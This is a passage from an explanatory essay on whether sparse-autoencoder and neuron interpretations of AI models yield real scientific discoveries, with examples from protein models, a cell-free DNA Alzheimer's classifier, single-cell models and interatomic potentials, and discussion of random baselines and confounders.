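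Korznikov and colleagues then compared ordinary SAEs with three deliberately weakened kinds on a real language model, Gemma 2 2B. The first had decoder columns fixed at random directions, so only its encoder could learn. The second had a fixed random encoder. In the third, the decoder columns could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting directions. If the usual tests measure whether an SAE has learned the model's features, all three should do badly.

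The interpretability test checks, much as Simon and Zou did, how well a written description predicts where a latent fires. The probing test uses a single latent to predict something about a text, such as whether a review is positive. Guessing would score 0.50. The causal editing test changes some latents to alter one fact without altering others, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French.

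The best handicapped SAEs came close to the ordinary ones in all three tests, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. But the last two of these scores came from different handicapped SAEs, as the results for BatchTopK show:

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
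| Columns kept near random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Columns fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The SAE that did so well in causal editing was also less random than it sounds, because its columns had plenty of room to learn. Korznikov and colleagues describe the columns' movement during training as very small, and they calculate that a random column has practically no chance of starting within the permitted angle of any given feature. But a column that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that start, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

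The SAE with fixed random columns scored 0.55 in causal editing. An edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because the score averages one part for changing the intended fact and one for leaving the others alone. This suggests that learned directions do matter for editing. The same SAE scored 0.69 in probing, which is harder to dismiss. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with tens of thousands of latents, some will align with almost any concept by chance.

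Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison on other layers and another model. The ordinary SAEs were significantly better in about two-thirds of the comparisons for probing and for editing, and in all of them for variance explained. So ordinary SAEs do learn something that the handicapped ones don't, but a good score on these tests is weak evidence that an SAE has learned it. The researchers describe their result as a criticism of the tests, not a judgment of SAEs.

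### Models with random weights

A random baseline can also randomise the model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. They replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average size and spread, trained ordinary SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a language model describe a sample of 100 latents from each SAE.

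The descriptions were often about as accurate for the random models as for the trained ones, especially among the larger models. When Heap and colleagues replaced the vector for each word with fresh noise every time the word appeared, accuracy dropped to nearly chance. This suggests that the interpretable latents in the random models came from the consistent vectors for words. A network with random weights still turns the same word into a similar activation each time, so an SAE can find a direction for that word, and a description such as "fires on the word 'Tuesday'" is accurate.

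Another measure did distinguish the random models from the trained ones. In the random models, a latent's strongest activations tended to fall on one word or a handful of words at every depth. In the trained models, they were spread over more and more words in the later layers, as expected if the model were building more abstract features. The variety of inputs that activate a latent is therefore better evidence of what the model learned than an accurate description of the latent, which may reflect the input text.

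### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 experiment. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain where the signal was significantly related to the task. The analysis had tested thousands of small volumes of the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

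Choosing among latents carries the same risk, as in the earlier example of picking the best zinc score from 10,240 latents. Comparing all of them with 433 annotations takes about 4.4 million tests, so a false-positive rate of one in a thousand would produce more than 4,000 matches by chance. Statisticians have standard corrections for this, and Simon and Zou required every match to hold up on proteins they had set aside.

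However, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that such corrections aren't enough, because a random network can produce an effect that is large and repeatable. Heap and colleagues' single-word latents are an example, and no correction for luck would remove them. The paper's remedy is to compare the trained model with many randomised copies instead of with chance:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random copies)

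If none of 100 random copies reaches the trained model's score, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20 copies, the lowest possible p is 1/21, just under the customary limit of 0.05.

The paper applies this to probes on BERT, an older language model. A probe on any layer could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than guessing. Yet no layer did significantly better than the same layer in 100 randomised copies of the model. Words such as "awful" reveal a reviewer's opinion before the network processes them, and enough of that information survives random layers for a probe to find it. In a similar test on parts of speech, only the middle layers did better than the random copies.

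What the comparison shows depends on which parts of the model are randomised. In a third test, probes were trained to predict the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations for their names. The random copies kept the trained model's word vectors and had only the layers above them randomised. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained model's final layers did clearly better than the random ones. Randomising the word vectors too would have made geographic information already in them appear to come from the layers.

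A low p-value shows that training gave the model something the random copies lack, but not that the features are identifiable. Both latents in the dictionary {a, a + b} would beat any number of random protein models, and one of them would still miss half the metal-binding sites.

### What shuffling a protein model's weights showed

A result from biology is more favourable. Simon and Zou shuffled the numbers within each of ESM-2's tables of weights, which kept the values but destroyed whatever the model had stored in their arrangement. They then trained SAEs on the shuffled model and compared the latents with Swiss-Prot in the usual way. The real model had up to 2,548 matching latents in a layer. The shuffled model had none, although hundreds of its latents responded to a single type of amino acid, such as leucine.

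Those latents are the protein equivalent of Heap and colleagues' single-word latents, and the SAEs found them for the same reason. The outcome differed because the labels came from a different source. In the language-model studies, each description came from the latent's own activations, so any consistent pattern, such as firing on "Tuesday", could get a high score. Curators had marked the zinc fingers and binding sites in Swiss-Prot without reference to ESM-2 or the SAE, so a latent can't match those annotations merely by being consistent.

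The control is also easier to pass for protein models. A single word often expresses a whole concept, so features in a random language model can match many concepts just by responding to individual words. A single amino acid reveals little about what a protein does, because the same twenty or so occur throughout nearly all proteins. The difference in vocabulary size may therefore explain some of the contrast between the two fields.

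Even so, the control is good evidence that the matches as a group depend on what ESM-2 learned, though much weaker evidence about any one latent. Suppose latent 4,117, the invented zinc detector, comes from the real model, and nothing like it appears in the shuffled one. That rules out the possibility that it came from the amino acid sequence alone, passed through random layers. We still wouldn't know whether ESM-2 uses a zinc-binding direction, or whether the SAE has merged two directions or absorbed part of one. For example, a latent that misses every zinc finger could still easily outperform the latents from the shuffled model.

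The control also doesn't test what the SAE itself contributes. Training an SAE with fixed random columns on the real ESM-2 would show how many of the 2,548 matches require learned directions. In Korznikov and colleagues' probing test, random directions did nearly as well as learned ones, so the answer isn't obvious.

Most latents have no Swiss-Prot label, and one that reflects something new to biology would probably be among them. For these latents, researchers have to rely on descriptions written from the latents' own activations, and that kind of evidence did little to distinguish trained language models from random ones.

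### Whether neurons make the SAE unnecessary

If the trouble lies in learning a dictionary, researchers could do without one. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata argued that they should go back to neurons. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped produce some of the early evidence that neurons mix unrelated concepts. He presents the essay as a working hypothesis and says in it that he and others misread that evidence.

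Goodfire's neurons are intermediate values computed by a block in each layer of these models. The block applies a nonlinear function to each value separately, then combines the results. These neurons differ from the entries in the activation list that earlier comparisons with ESM-2 used. Because the nonlinear function acts on them one at a time, they are distinct units in the network's own computation. They also don't depend on an SAE's seed or penalty.

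A standard example of superposition came from an image model in which a car feature seemed to spread into several dog neurons, as if the network were storing it there for later. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network reads the car feature back out of those neurons. He attributes much of the remaining mixture of meanings within neurons to growth during training. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy", so its meanings look unrelated unless one has seen the steps between them. From preliminary checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neurons have one main job, counting a neuron's positive and negative values separately, though he says the figure depends on what counts as a single job and how weak an activation one includes.

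In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported measurements on a larger Qwen model in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. For each word, they set the weakest 92% of the neuron activations to zero, and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write descriptions of neurons. Using a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. The comparison with random text made this easier, because a specialised neuron would rarely fire on such text.

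Other tests were more demanding. Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron's strong activations with values that a model had predicted from the description alone. This undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron. The agents also used the descriptions to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Neither result would be likely if the descriptions captured only a superficial pattern in the examples.

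Further support came from Anthropic's fellowship programme. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model adds the name "John" for two unrelated inputs, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, though most of those neurons represented something related to the fact.

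inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, questioned how far Goodfire's results extend, noting that the paper's sparsity figures came from one model and measuring 23 others with the same 2.9% limit on the rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the larger models have so many more neurons. A computation that uses hundreds of units at every step isn't necessarily easy to follow, even if each unit is legible. Even in Goodfire's own test, 320 neurons in the selected parts of each layer remained active per token, five times as many as the 64 latents that Biohub's SAE keeps for each residue.

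testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, accepts much of the work but argues that the result depends on which texts Goodfire used, and suggests trying nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. The objection matters for discovery as well, since a description that fits familiar inputs may fail on the unusual ones that a scientist cares about.

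All of this evidence comes from image and language models. Reviews of biological models still present the older view. *From conservation scores to language models*, which covers the interpretation of genetic variants, describes neurons in protein models as encoding several concepts at once and cites SAE work on ESM-2. Simon and Zou found that far more latents than neurons match an annotation, but the neurons they counted were entries in ESM-2's activation list, not the units inside each layer, so the finding does not directly refute Goodfire's claim.

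A direct test would score those inner units against Swiss-Prot, both in the real ESM-2 and in a shuffled copy. If the units matched as many kinds of annotation as the latents do, biologists could study ESM-2 without an SAE and would no longer have to worry about absorption or the SAE's seed. The units would still depend on the random weights ESM-2 started from.

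## Whether the feature tracks nature or the way the data were made

A feature can be a real part of the model and still track the wrong thing, as when a latent thought to track zinc actually tracks one group of bacteria. Changing the seed or the dictionary wouldn't expose this problem, because it comes from the protein model's training data. To find it, we have to compare the model with the part of the world it is supposed to describe.

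### Link uncertainty

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan uses the term "link uncertainty" for a lack of scientific evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon it is meant to explain. She argues that link uncertainty limits what scientists can understand through a model more than the model's opacity does.

Her first example is a fully transparent model. The economist Thomas Schelling placed two types of coin on a checkerboard and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other type. The coins soon separated into blocks by type. This showed how a city could become segregated, but the model couldn't explain why real cities are segregated until researchers had evidence that people's preferences about neighbours affect where they move. Even limited evidence of that came only many years later.

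Sullivan then compares three equally opaque neural networks. One identifies melanoma from photographs of moles. Doctors already had extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer, so the network can add to their understanding. The second, called deep patient, predicts diseases from medical records. It did badly on uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its makers suspected the reason was that doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test is weak evidence about a patient. Sullivan takes this as a sign that the model partly tracks doctors' decisions to order tests. The third network predicted from dating-site photographs whether someone was gay, and scored 91% for men when it had five pictures of each. Its makers offered this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence sexual orientation. But they noted that the network relied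 on grooming and on the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones before birth.

The three cases are a good argument that the link matters, but a less convincing one about opacity. Opacity is the same in all three, so they can't show what difference it would make to understand one of the networks better. The role of grooming was also discovered only because someone investigated what the network was responding to. Finding out which features a model uses is often the first step in checking the link. Sullivan allows for this in later work by distinguishing a model's inner details from the higher-level features it relies on, and counting those features as relevant to the link.

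Jensen (2025), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, objects to the comparison with toy models like Schelling's. Jensen argues that machine-learned models are already grounded in data, and that scientists lack knowledge of the causal mechanisms behind the relationships these models find. That is often true, but fitting a model to measurements links it only to the measurements. Deep Patient was trained on real medical records, and it learned partly how doctors work.

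### A model of DNA fragments in blood

Goodfire's Alzheimer's biomarker shows how much can remain uncertain after interpretability has identified what drives a prediction. The model behind it analyses cell-free DNA, the short DNA fragments that dying cells release into the blood. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein spools called nucleosomes. About 147 base pairs wrap around each spool, and another protein holds roughly 20 more, according to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations*. These proteins protect the DNA from enzymes that cut it, so the most common fragment length in blood is about 167 base pairs. Many fragments also carry methyl groups, chemical marks whose pattern differs between types of cell. A blood sample therefore contains clues about which cells died and how.

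The company Prima Mente built Pleiades, a model of such DNA. *Human whole epigenome modelling for clinical applications with Pleiades* (2025) describes three versions trained on up to 1.9 trillion tokens, the largest with 7 billion parameters. Each token is either one letter of DNA or a mark for a methyl group.

To detect Alzheimer's, Prima Mente used blood from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had the diagnosis. The patients and healthy controls were similar in age and sex. The samples yielded more than 30 billion DNA fragments, and the company kept those from regions of the genome where methylation differs between the relevant cell types. A second network combined Pleiades's activations for these fragments into a summary of each region, then combined these summaries into a prediction for each person.

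Goodfire trained an SAE on the last layer of Pleiades and then used gradient attribution, which estimates a latent's contribution from how quickly the prediction changes with the latent's value. Nine latents accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. Goodfire had expected methylation to matter most. But the nine latents may be a single finding, since an SAE can split one continuous quantity among several latents that each cover part of its range.

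Goodfire also plotted the activations using PCA. Fragments of increasing length lay along a U-shaped curve, and Goodfire took bends in the curve at biologically important lengths as further support. But PCA tends to produce a U from anything that changes gradually, as it did with the three villages in a row, so the U shows only that Pleiades has similar activations for fragments of similar length. The bends could still be evidence, but Goodfire calls 167 base pairs a point of minimum curvature in one place and a peak in another.

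The more important test used fragment lengths instead of Pleiades's activations. Goodfire calculated seven measures of length, such as the median and the share of fragments shorter than a nucleosome core, in each of 354 regions, which gave 2,478 candidates. It then drew 100 bootstrap samples, each a random selection from the training group in which some people appear more than once and others not at all. Eleven candidates were useful in at least 90 of the samples, and Goodfire put them into a logistic regression, a simple formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability.

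The bootstrap helps remove measures that depend on a few unusual people, but it can't remove confounding, because every bootstrap sample comes from the same 81 people. If a clinic had handled the patients' blood differently from the controls', that difference would show up in nearly all 100 bootstrap samples.

### How much 25 people can show

Goodfire tested the formula on 25 people from another cohort, OPTIMA, and reported the result as an AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen control. Suppose three patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two controls score 0.5 and 0.2. The patient scores higher in five of the six possible patient-control pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect classifier gives 1.

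| Measures in the classifier | AUROC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67–0.99 |
| Fragment length and cell type | 0.83 | 0.65–0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals give a rough range of true values that fit the data. For fragment length, the range runs from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect. Halving its width would take about four times as many people. Still, if the 25 people were split about evenly between patients and controls, a classifier that guessed at random would score 0.78 or more only about once in a hundred tries. So the formula probably picked up some difference between the two groups.

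There is less support for Goodfire's claim that fragment length generalises better than the markers in earlier research. The true value could be as high as 0.79 for methylation and as low as 0.56 for fragment length. The widths of the intervals imply standard errors of about 0.13 and 0.10. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.13² + 0.10²), or about 0.16. The observed difference of 0.23 is 1.4 times that, below the usual threshold of about 2. But the results aren't independent, because both classifiers scored the same 25 people, so a person-by-person comparison could give stronger evidence for or against the claim.

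Goodfire also ran its "final classifier", which may be the one that combines all three kinds of measure, on data from people with Parkinson's disease. The AUROC was 0.51, with an interval from 0.41 to 0.62. This is evidence that the classifier doesn't detect brain disease in general, or poor health. It provides little evidence about whether the Alzheimer's patients' blood was handled differently from the controls', because the Parkinson's samples would have had their own handling routine.

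### Other reasons for a difference in fragment length

A confounder has to differ between patients and controls, so handling everyone's blood equally carelessly would only add noise. Confounding can arise if the two groups gave blood in different places, at different times of day or in different years.

The time blood spends in the tube is an obvious candidate. White blood cells start to break down after a blood draw and release long pieces of DNA. *Pre‐analytical optimization of cell‐free DNA and extracellular vesicle‐derived DNA for mutation detection* reports significantly more cell-free DNA in blood that had stood for 24 hours. *Evaluation of pre-analytical factors affecting plasma DNA analysis* examined 219 clinical samples and found shorter fragments in those processed immediately than in archived ones.

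Suppose 30 of every 100 fragments in a fresh blood sample are short, and a delay in processing adds 25 long ones. The short share falls from 30% to 30/125, or 24%. Goodfire suggests that unusually short fragments are associated with Alzheimer's. The same pattern would appear if a clinic had processed patients' blood promptly and controls' blood late.

Good procedures can prevent this. The study of 219 samples also took blood from 23 healthy volunteers, and found no significant difference in fragment size between ordinary tubes processed within an hour and special preserving tubes processed after 24 or 72 hours. But a laboratory can't control everything that happens before blood is drawn. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which the share of short fragments rose half an hour after a meal, then fell after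 two hours. If the controls had fasted and the patients hadn't, a classifier might tell the two groups apart by whether they had recently eaten.

The next laboratory steps can also change the fragment lengths. DNA extraction kits differ significantly in the fragment sizes they recover. A library kit then attaches short artificial sequences, called adapters, that let a machine read the fragments. Wang, Mennea and colleagues (2025), in *A standardized framework for robust fragmentomic feature extraction from cell-free DNA sequencing*, prepared DNA from the blood of ten healthy donors with nine library kits and processed the results with ten combinations of software settings. The settings affected the measured lengths more than the kits did.

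One example from Wang and colleagues is an artifact in the strict sense. Their machine read 150 bases from each end of a fragment, so on a shorter fragment it read past the end and into the adapter. Some ways of calculating fragment length then give the wrong result. With three of the kits, this error produced a peak at around 140 base pairs, which disappeared when they calculated the length correctly. A researcher could have mistaken the peak for a sign of nucleosomes, because 147 base pairs of DNA wrap around a nucleosome core.

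Differences between laboratories can remain even when the software is correct. When Wang and colleagues compared 430 healthy samples from seven published studies, the samples still grouped by study and by the kits used. Such differences between sets of samples are called batch effects, and they become confounders if one batch contains a larger share of patients than another.

Age is a less serious concern in the Alzheimer's case. The training groups were similar in age, so the classifier had little chance to learn it. Liu and colleagues also report that average fragment sizes barely change with age when laboratories standardise sample handling. However, they describe finer analyses in which elderly people had less DNA from certain regions, such as the starts of genes. Goodfire's measures are also region-specific, so matching by age was worthwhile.

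### What the safeguards remove

Goodfire used rank-normalisation to reduce batch effects. For each person and each measure, it replaced the values in the 354 regions with their ranks. Suppose three regions have average fragment lengths of 160, 165 and 170, and a delay in processing adds 5 to each. The ranks are still 1, 2 and 3, so the delay does not affect the classifier.

That works only if the disturbance leaves the order unchanged. If the delay added 12 in the first region and 5 in the others, the values would be 172, 170 and 175, and the first two regions would swap ranks. Laboratories introduce uneven disturbances when they copy the DNA many times before reading it, because fragments with very many or very few of the letters G and C copy poorly. *GCparagon* notes that the size of this bias can differ even between two libraries made from the same starting material. *GCfix* adds that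 it depends on the tube, the processing time and the kit. Regions differ in their G and C content, so a change in handling could change their order.

Success in a second cohort is good evidence against a different set of problems, one-off accidents in the first study. The samples in the second cohort, OPTIMA, had been collected and sequenced differently, and the doctors had used another diagnostic method. If one sequencing run in the first study happened to contain mostly patients, the classifier might have learned to recognise that run, but this wouldn't have helped it with OPTIMA.

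Agreement between the two cohorts does less to rule out differences that tend to go with the diagnosis in both places. People with Alzheimer's take different medicines, may eat at different times, and often attend a clinic while controls visit a research unit. Both cohorts also come from Oxford projects (OPTIMA is the Oxford Project to Investigate Memory and Ageing), so their routines may have had more in common than those of two unrelated hospitals.

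Some independent evidence links Alzheimer's to fragment length. Liu and colleagues cite an exploratory study in which Alzheimer's patients had about as much cell-free DNA as healthy elderly people, but significantly less of it in fragments of around 166 and 500 base pairs. Goodfire says that earlier research had connected Alzheimer's with methylation but not with fragment length, and seems to have missed this study. The study makes Goodfire's result less surprising and somewhat more credible, though handling could have affected its samples too.

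No larger test of the 11-measure classifier appears to have been published. The biotechnology news outlet GEN reports that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with a success rate of 89%, or 97% when combined with protein markers, and that Prima Mente is using it in a clinical study at 15 UK sites. Those figures are for the whole model, which could use fragment length, methylation and anything else in the data, so they don't show how well fragment length works on its own. The abstract of *Generating and decoding methylated DNA with a Human Epigenetic Foundation Model*, a 2026 paper on Pleiades, mentions cell-free DNA but not Alzheimer's.

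A fairly cheap experiment could test the effect of handling directly. Researchers could draw several tubes from each healthy volunteer, vary the waiting time, tube type and extraction kit, and run the classifier on all of them. Since nobody's health changes between tubes, any consistent change in the score would come from the handling. If the scores barely changed, differences in handling would be a much less plausible explanation. Testing the other possible explanations, such as medicines and meals, would require a larger study that recorded them.

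### Proteins from well-studied species

Protein databases also have a sampling problem, because biologists have sequenced some branches of life far more thoroughly than others. Frances Ding and Jacob Steinhardt showed in 2024 that this affects protein language models. These models can estimate how likely a sequence is, and engineers often use that estimate to help judge whether a new protein will work. Ding and Steinhardt compared versions of the same proteins from different species and found that some species consistently got higher likelihoods across proteins. Much of the difference came from how often each species appeared in the databases.

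They also showed that the bias can harm protein design, for example when engineers want a protein to withstand heat. Changes that raise a sequence's likelihood tend to make it more like those of well-sampled species. If the starting protein comes from a rarely sequenced hot-spring microbe, those changes may remove what made it stable.

Later work by Cade Gordon, Amy Lu and Pieter Abbeel found a related problem in predicting the effects of mutations. The models did worse on proteins to which they gave either very low or very high likelihoods. More data about a protein's relatives doesn't always improve predictions about the protein.

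A latent can pick up the same bias and still score very well. Imagine a test set of 1,000 proteins, 60 of which bind zinc. Sixty of the proteins come from one group of bacteria, and 54 of those bind zinc. A latent that fires on every protein from that group, and on nothing else, has a precision and recall of 54/60 each. Its F1 is 0.90, higher than the 0.82 of latent 4,117, the hypothetical zinc detector. Yet it carries no information about zinc binding beyond whether a protein belongs to that group.

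Researchers can check whether the latent tracks zinc binding or ancestry by testing it separately on bacterial proteins and on the rest. Among the 60 bacterial proteins, it fires as readily on the six that don't bind zinc as on the 54 that do. Among the other 940, it misses all six that bind zinc. Testing it on more proteins from the same database wouldn't help, because they would have the same imbalance, so researchers should hold out whole groups of species or families of proteins instead of choosing test proteins at random. A latent that still finds zinc sites in distant organisms is much less likely to be a marker of ancestry.

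Even that test can wrongly reject a latent that tracks a real biological feature, because some features occur in only one group of organisms and the latent would fail in every other group. To distinguish such a latent from a marker of ancestry, researchers would need proteins that come from the same group but lack the feature.

### Technical signals in models of single cells

Single-cell models learn from measurements of how much RNA each gene has produced in individual cells, usually pooled from many laboratories. These measurements depend on the cell's type and activity, but also on how deeply the laboratory sequenced the cell and which chemistry it used. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) applied SAEs to three widely used models, scGPT, scFoundation and Geneformer, and found latents for both biological and technical signals. The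 signals were present after the models' initial training, before anyone had adapted the models to a particular task.

We should expect this from the way the models learn. A model trained to predict hidden gene measurements will make smaller errors if it can detect which batch they came from, such as which laboratory or machine produced them. A latent for a batch may therefore pass all the tests of whether a latent belongs to the model, by being stable across seeds, important to the model's predictions and absent from a model with random weights.

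Some signals are hard to classify even when their origin is known. To measure cells one at a time, a laboratory first has to break up the tissue, which can switch on stress genes. A latent for those genes would respond to a real change in the cells, and would be an artifact only if someone presented it as a feature of cells in the living body.

The same study changed the values of latents to reduce technical effects while preserving the main biological signal. This is useful only if researchers correctly identify which latents are technical. If one laboratory measured ten patients and another measured ten healthy people, a latent that separates the two groups could represent the disease or the laboratory. Setting it to zero to remove the laboratory's effect would also remove the disease's. If each laboratory had instead measured five patients and five healthy people, a latent for the laboratory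 would have the same average in patients and healthy people, and researchers could remove it safely.

Statistical corrections have the same limitation. Wang and colleagues tried a standard batch correction on their blood data, which included samples from 752 cancer patients, and the differences between cancer and healthy samples remained. They still advise caution, especially with early cancers, where the difference is small enough that a correction could erase it.

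### Features of an approximation

Most training data for interatomic potentials are computed with DFT, an approximate quantum-mechanical method. A latent could reflect the approximation or the choice of which arrangements of atoms to calculate.

The approximation matters most where it leaves out physics. PBE, one of the most widely used versions of DFT, largely misses the weak attraction that holds the layers of graphite together. A potential trained only on uncorrected PBE calculations would predict that the layers barely stick together. If a researcher found a latent for "layers that slide apart freely", that description would be wrong about real graphite even if it fit every structure in the training data.

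The choice of structures caused an error that Bowen Deng and colleagues named systematic softening in 2024. They tested three potentials meant to cover most of the periodic table (M3GNet, CHGNet and MACE) on surfaces, crystal defects, vibrations and atoms moving through solids. All three tended to underestimate how steeply the energy rises when atoms leave their preferred positions. Deng and colleagues attributed this to training data drawn mostly from structures close to equilibrium, where the forces are small.

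The effect of this error can be estimated by treating an atom as if it were on a spring. Near equilibrium, the energy of an atom at distance x from its resting place is roughly ½kx², and the force pulling it back is kx. If the true stiffness k is 10 and the potential has learned 8, every force is 20% too small. The frequency of vibration depends on the square root of k, so it comes out about 11% too low. Physicists are interested in soft vibrations because a frequency that falls towards zero can mean that a crystal is about to change its structure. If the predicted frequencies are too low, a latent that fires below some fixed frequency would pick out too many crystals, and some of the apparent discoveries would be products of the training set.

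The error is regular. Deng and colleagues found that further training on just one extra calculation could correct much of it, which makes sense if the potential is too soft by a similar proportion throughout. A latent that tracks stiffness might then rank materials correctly even though the absolute values are wrong. But another potential trained on the same calculations would probably also be too soft, so agreement between the two wouldn't reveal the error.

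A researcher could use the dataset codes in Wood and colleagues' potentials to look for the influence of the approximation, by keeping the atoms fixed, changing only the code, and seeing which latents change. Latents that change are at least partly representing how the calculation was done. The rest could still reflect an error shared by all the datasets, since they all rely on some version of DFT. Checking for that requires a more accurate quantum-mechanical method or a measurement on the real material.

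## Rediscovery, missing labels and new findings

Whether a feature is a discovery also depends on what people already knew. Even if latent 4,117, the hypothetical zinc detector, passed every test described so far, showing that it belongs to the model and tracks nature, it would reliably mark sites that biochemists already know how to recognise. The usual way of checking features also favours the ones that people already knew about.

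### True, new and justified

A discovery is a true claim that nobody knew before and that the people making it have good reason to believe. If they lack good reason, it is a lucky guess, and if somebody already knew it, it is a rediscovery.

A motif missing from Swiss-Prot may still be listed in another database or familiar to specialists. It is new to science only if no database or specialist could have supplied it.

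A discovery can also be a new relation between familiar things. Peng and colleagues give the example of someone who knows what surprise is but doesn't know that it predicts how many people click on a headline. Similarly, Goodfire claims that the lengths of DNA fragments in blood, which researchers have measured for years, differ in people with Alzheimer's. Anyone with blood samples and diagnoses can test this. A claim that a latent represents a new kind of thing, such as an unrecognised motif, is harder to check because nobody has an established way to measure the motif.

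### When opacity does no harm

Since Hans Reichenbach's work in 1938, philosophers of science have distinguished the context of discovery, how someone arrives at an idea, from the context of justification, the reasons for believing it. The first name is slightly misleading here, because the idea may turn out to be false or already known.

In *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, Duede (2022) uses the distinction to answer philosophers who doubt that scientists can justify conclusions from networks they don't understand. Duede argues that opacity is a problem when scientists treat a network's output as the finding, but not when the output only suggests what to investigate, because the justification then comes from elsewhere.

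The best example is about knots. Mathematicians describe a knot by geometric quantities and by algebraic ones, such as a whole number called the signature, and some suspected a connection between the two kinds. They trained a network to predict the signature from the geometry. It was right about 78% of the time, against 25% for guessing. They then measured which inputs affected the predictions most, and three stood out. From these three they built a new quantity, the natural slope, and guessed how it was related to the signature. A search for counterexamples showed that the guess was wrong, so they revised it and proved the following for every knot K of a large class (the hyperbolic knots):

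|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

Here σ is the signature, c is a constant, vol is the volume of the space around the knot, and inj is a length that becomes small where that space is narrow. The theorem limits how far the slope can be from twice the signature. Its proof doesn't involve the network, and the theorem would still be true if the network had been badly trained.

Duede's other example is less secure. A network predicted where aftershocks would follow an earthquake with an AUROC of 0.85, against 0.583 for the best existing theory. Researchers then found three physical quantities that accounted for nearly all the variation in its predictions, and Duede credits the network with improving the theory. But in 2019 Arnaud Mignan and Marco Broccardo matched its accuracy with a formula with only two fitted numbers, and concluded that the network offered no new insight. Still, they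 made this case from earthquake data without needing to understand the network, which supports Duede's general point.

The argument covers cases where a latent prompts an experiment. If latent 4,117 leads a researcher to replace a histidine in a real protein, and the protein stops binding zinc, the experiment is the justification, and how the sparse autoencoder (SAE) arrived at the latent no longer matters. The argument doesn't cover someone who announces a new protein motif because a latent in ESM-2 responds to it. The latent is then the evidence, so every doubt about the SAE, the model and its training data is also a doubt about the motif.

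Latents are also weaker suggestions than the one the mathematicians had. The knot network's accuracy was direct evidence that a relation existed between quantities mathematicians had already defined. ESM-2's accuracy measures the whole model, so it isn't direct evidence about any single latent, and a latent has no definition until someone describes it. Biologists also can't confirm a latent with a proof. A laboratory that can run only twenty experiments needs some evidence to decide which of thousands of latents to test.

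### The best-validated features are the least new

That evidence usually comes from matching latents to annotations. A latent can score well only by matching something that curators have already recorded, so the latents with the best evidence are the least likely to be new. If a latent matches nothing, the comparison provides hardly any evidence about it.

Simon and Zou set the pattern with InterPLM, posted in late 2024 and later published in *Nature Methods*. Their main results all depend on Swiss-Prot annotations, and they count a match by a "domain-adjusted" F1 score, which counts recall by region instead of by residue. A latent that fires at two positions in tyrosine recombinases shows how much the adjustment matters. Its precision on the 45 recombinases in the test set is 1.0, but its recall by residue is 0.011, so its ordinary F1 would be about 0.02. Counting recall by region raises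 the F1 to 1.0.

The adjusted score shows that the latent is an excellent marker of the family, but not why it responds to those two positions. The latent would also score 1.0 if it marked any other two positions in every recombinase and nowhere else. If this latent contains anything new, it is probably in the choice of positions, which the score doesn't measure.

Other studies of ESM-2 have also mostly recovered known biology. Adams and colleagues found that the model combines generic features with ones specific to a protein family. They used latents to identify known sequence patterns that affect a protein's heat stability and its location in the cell. Also in 2025, Onkar Gujral and colleagues linked many latents to terms in the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what genes and proteins do.

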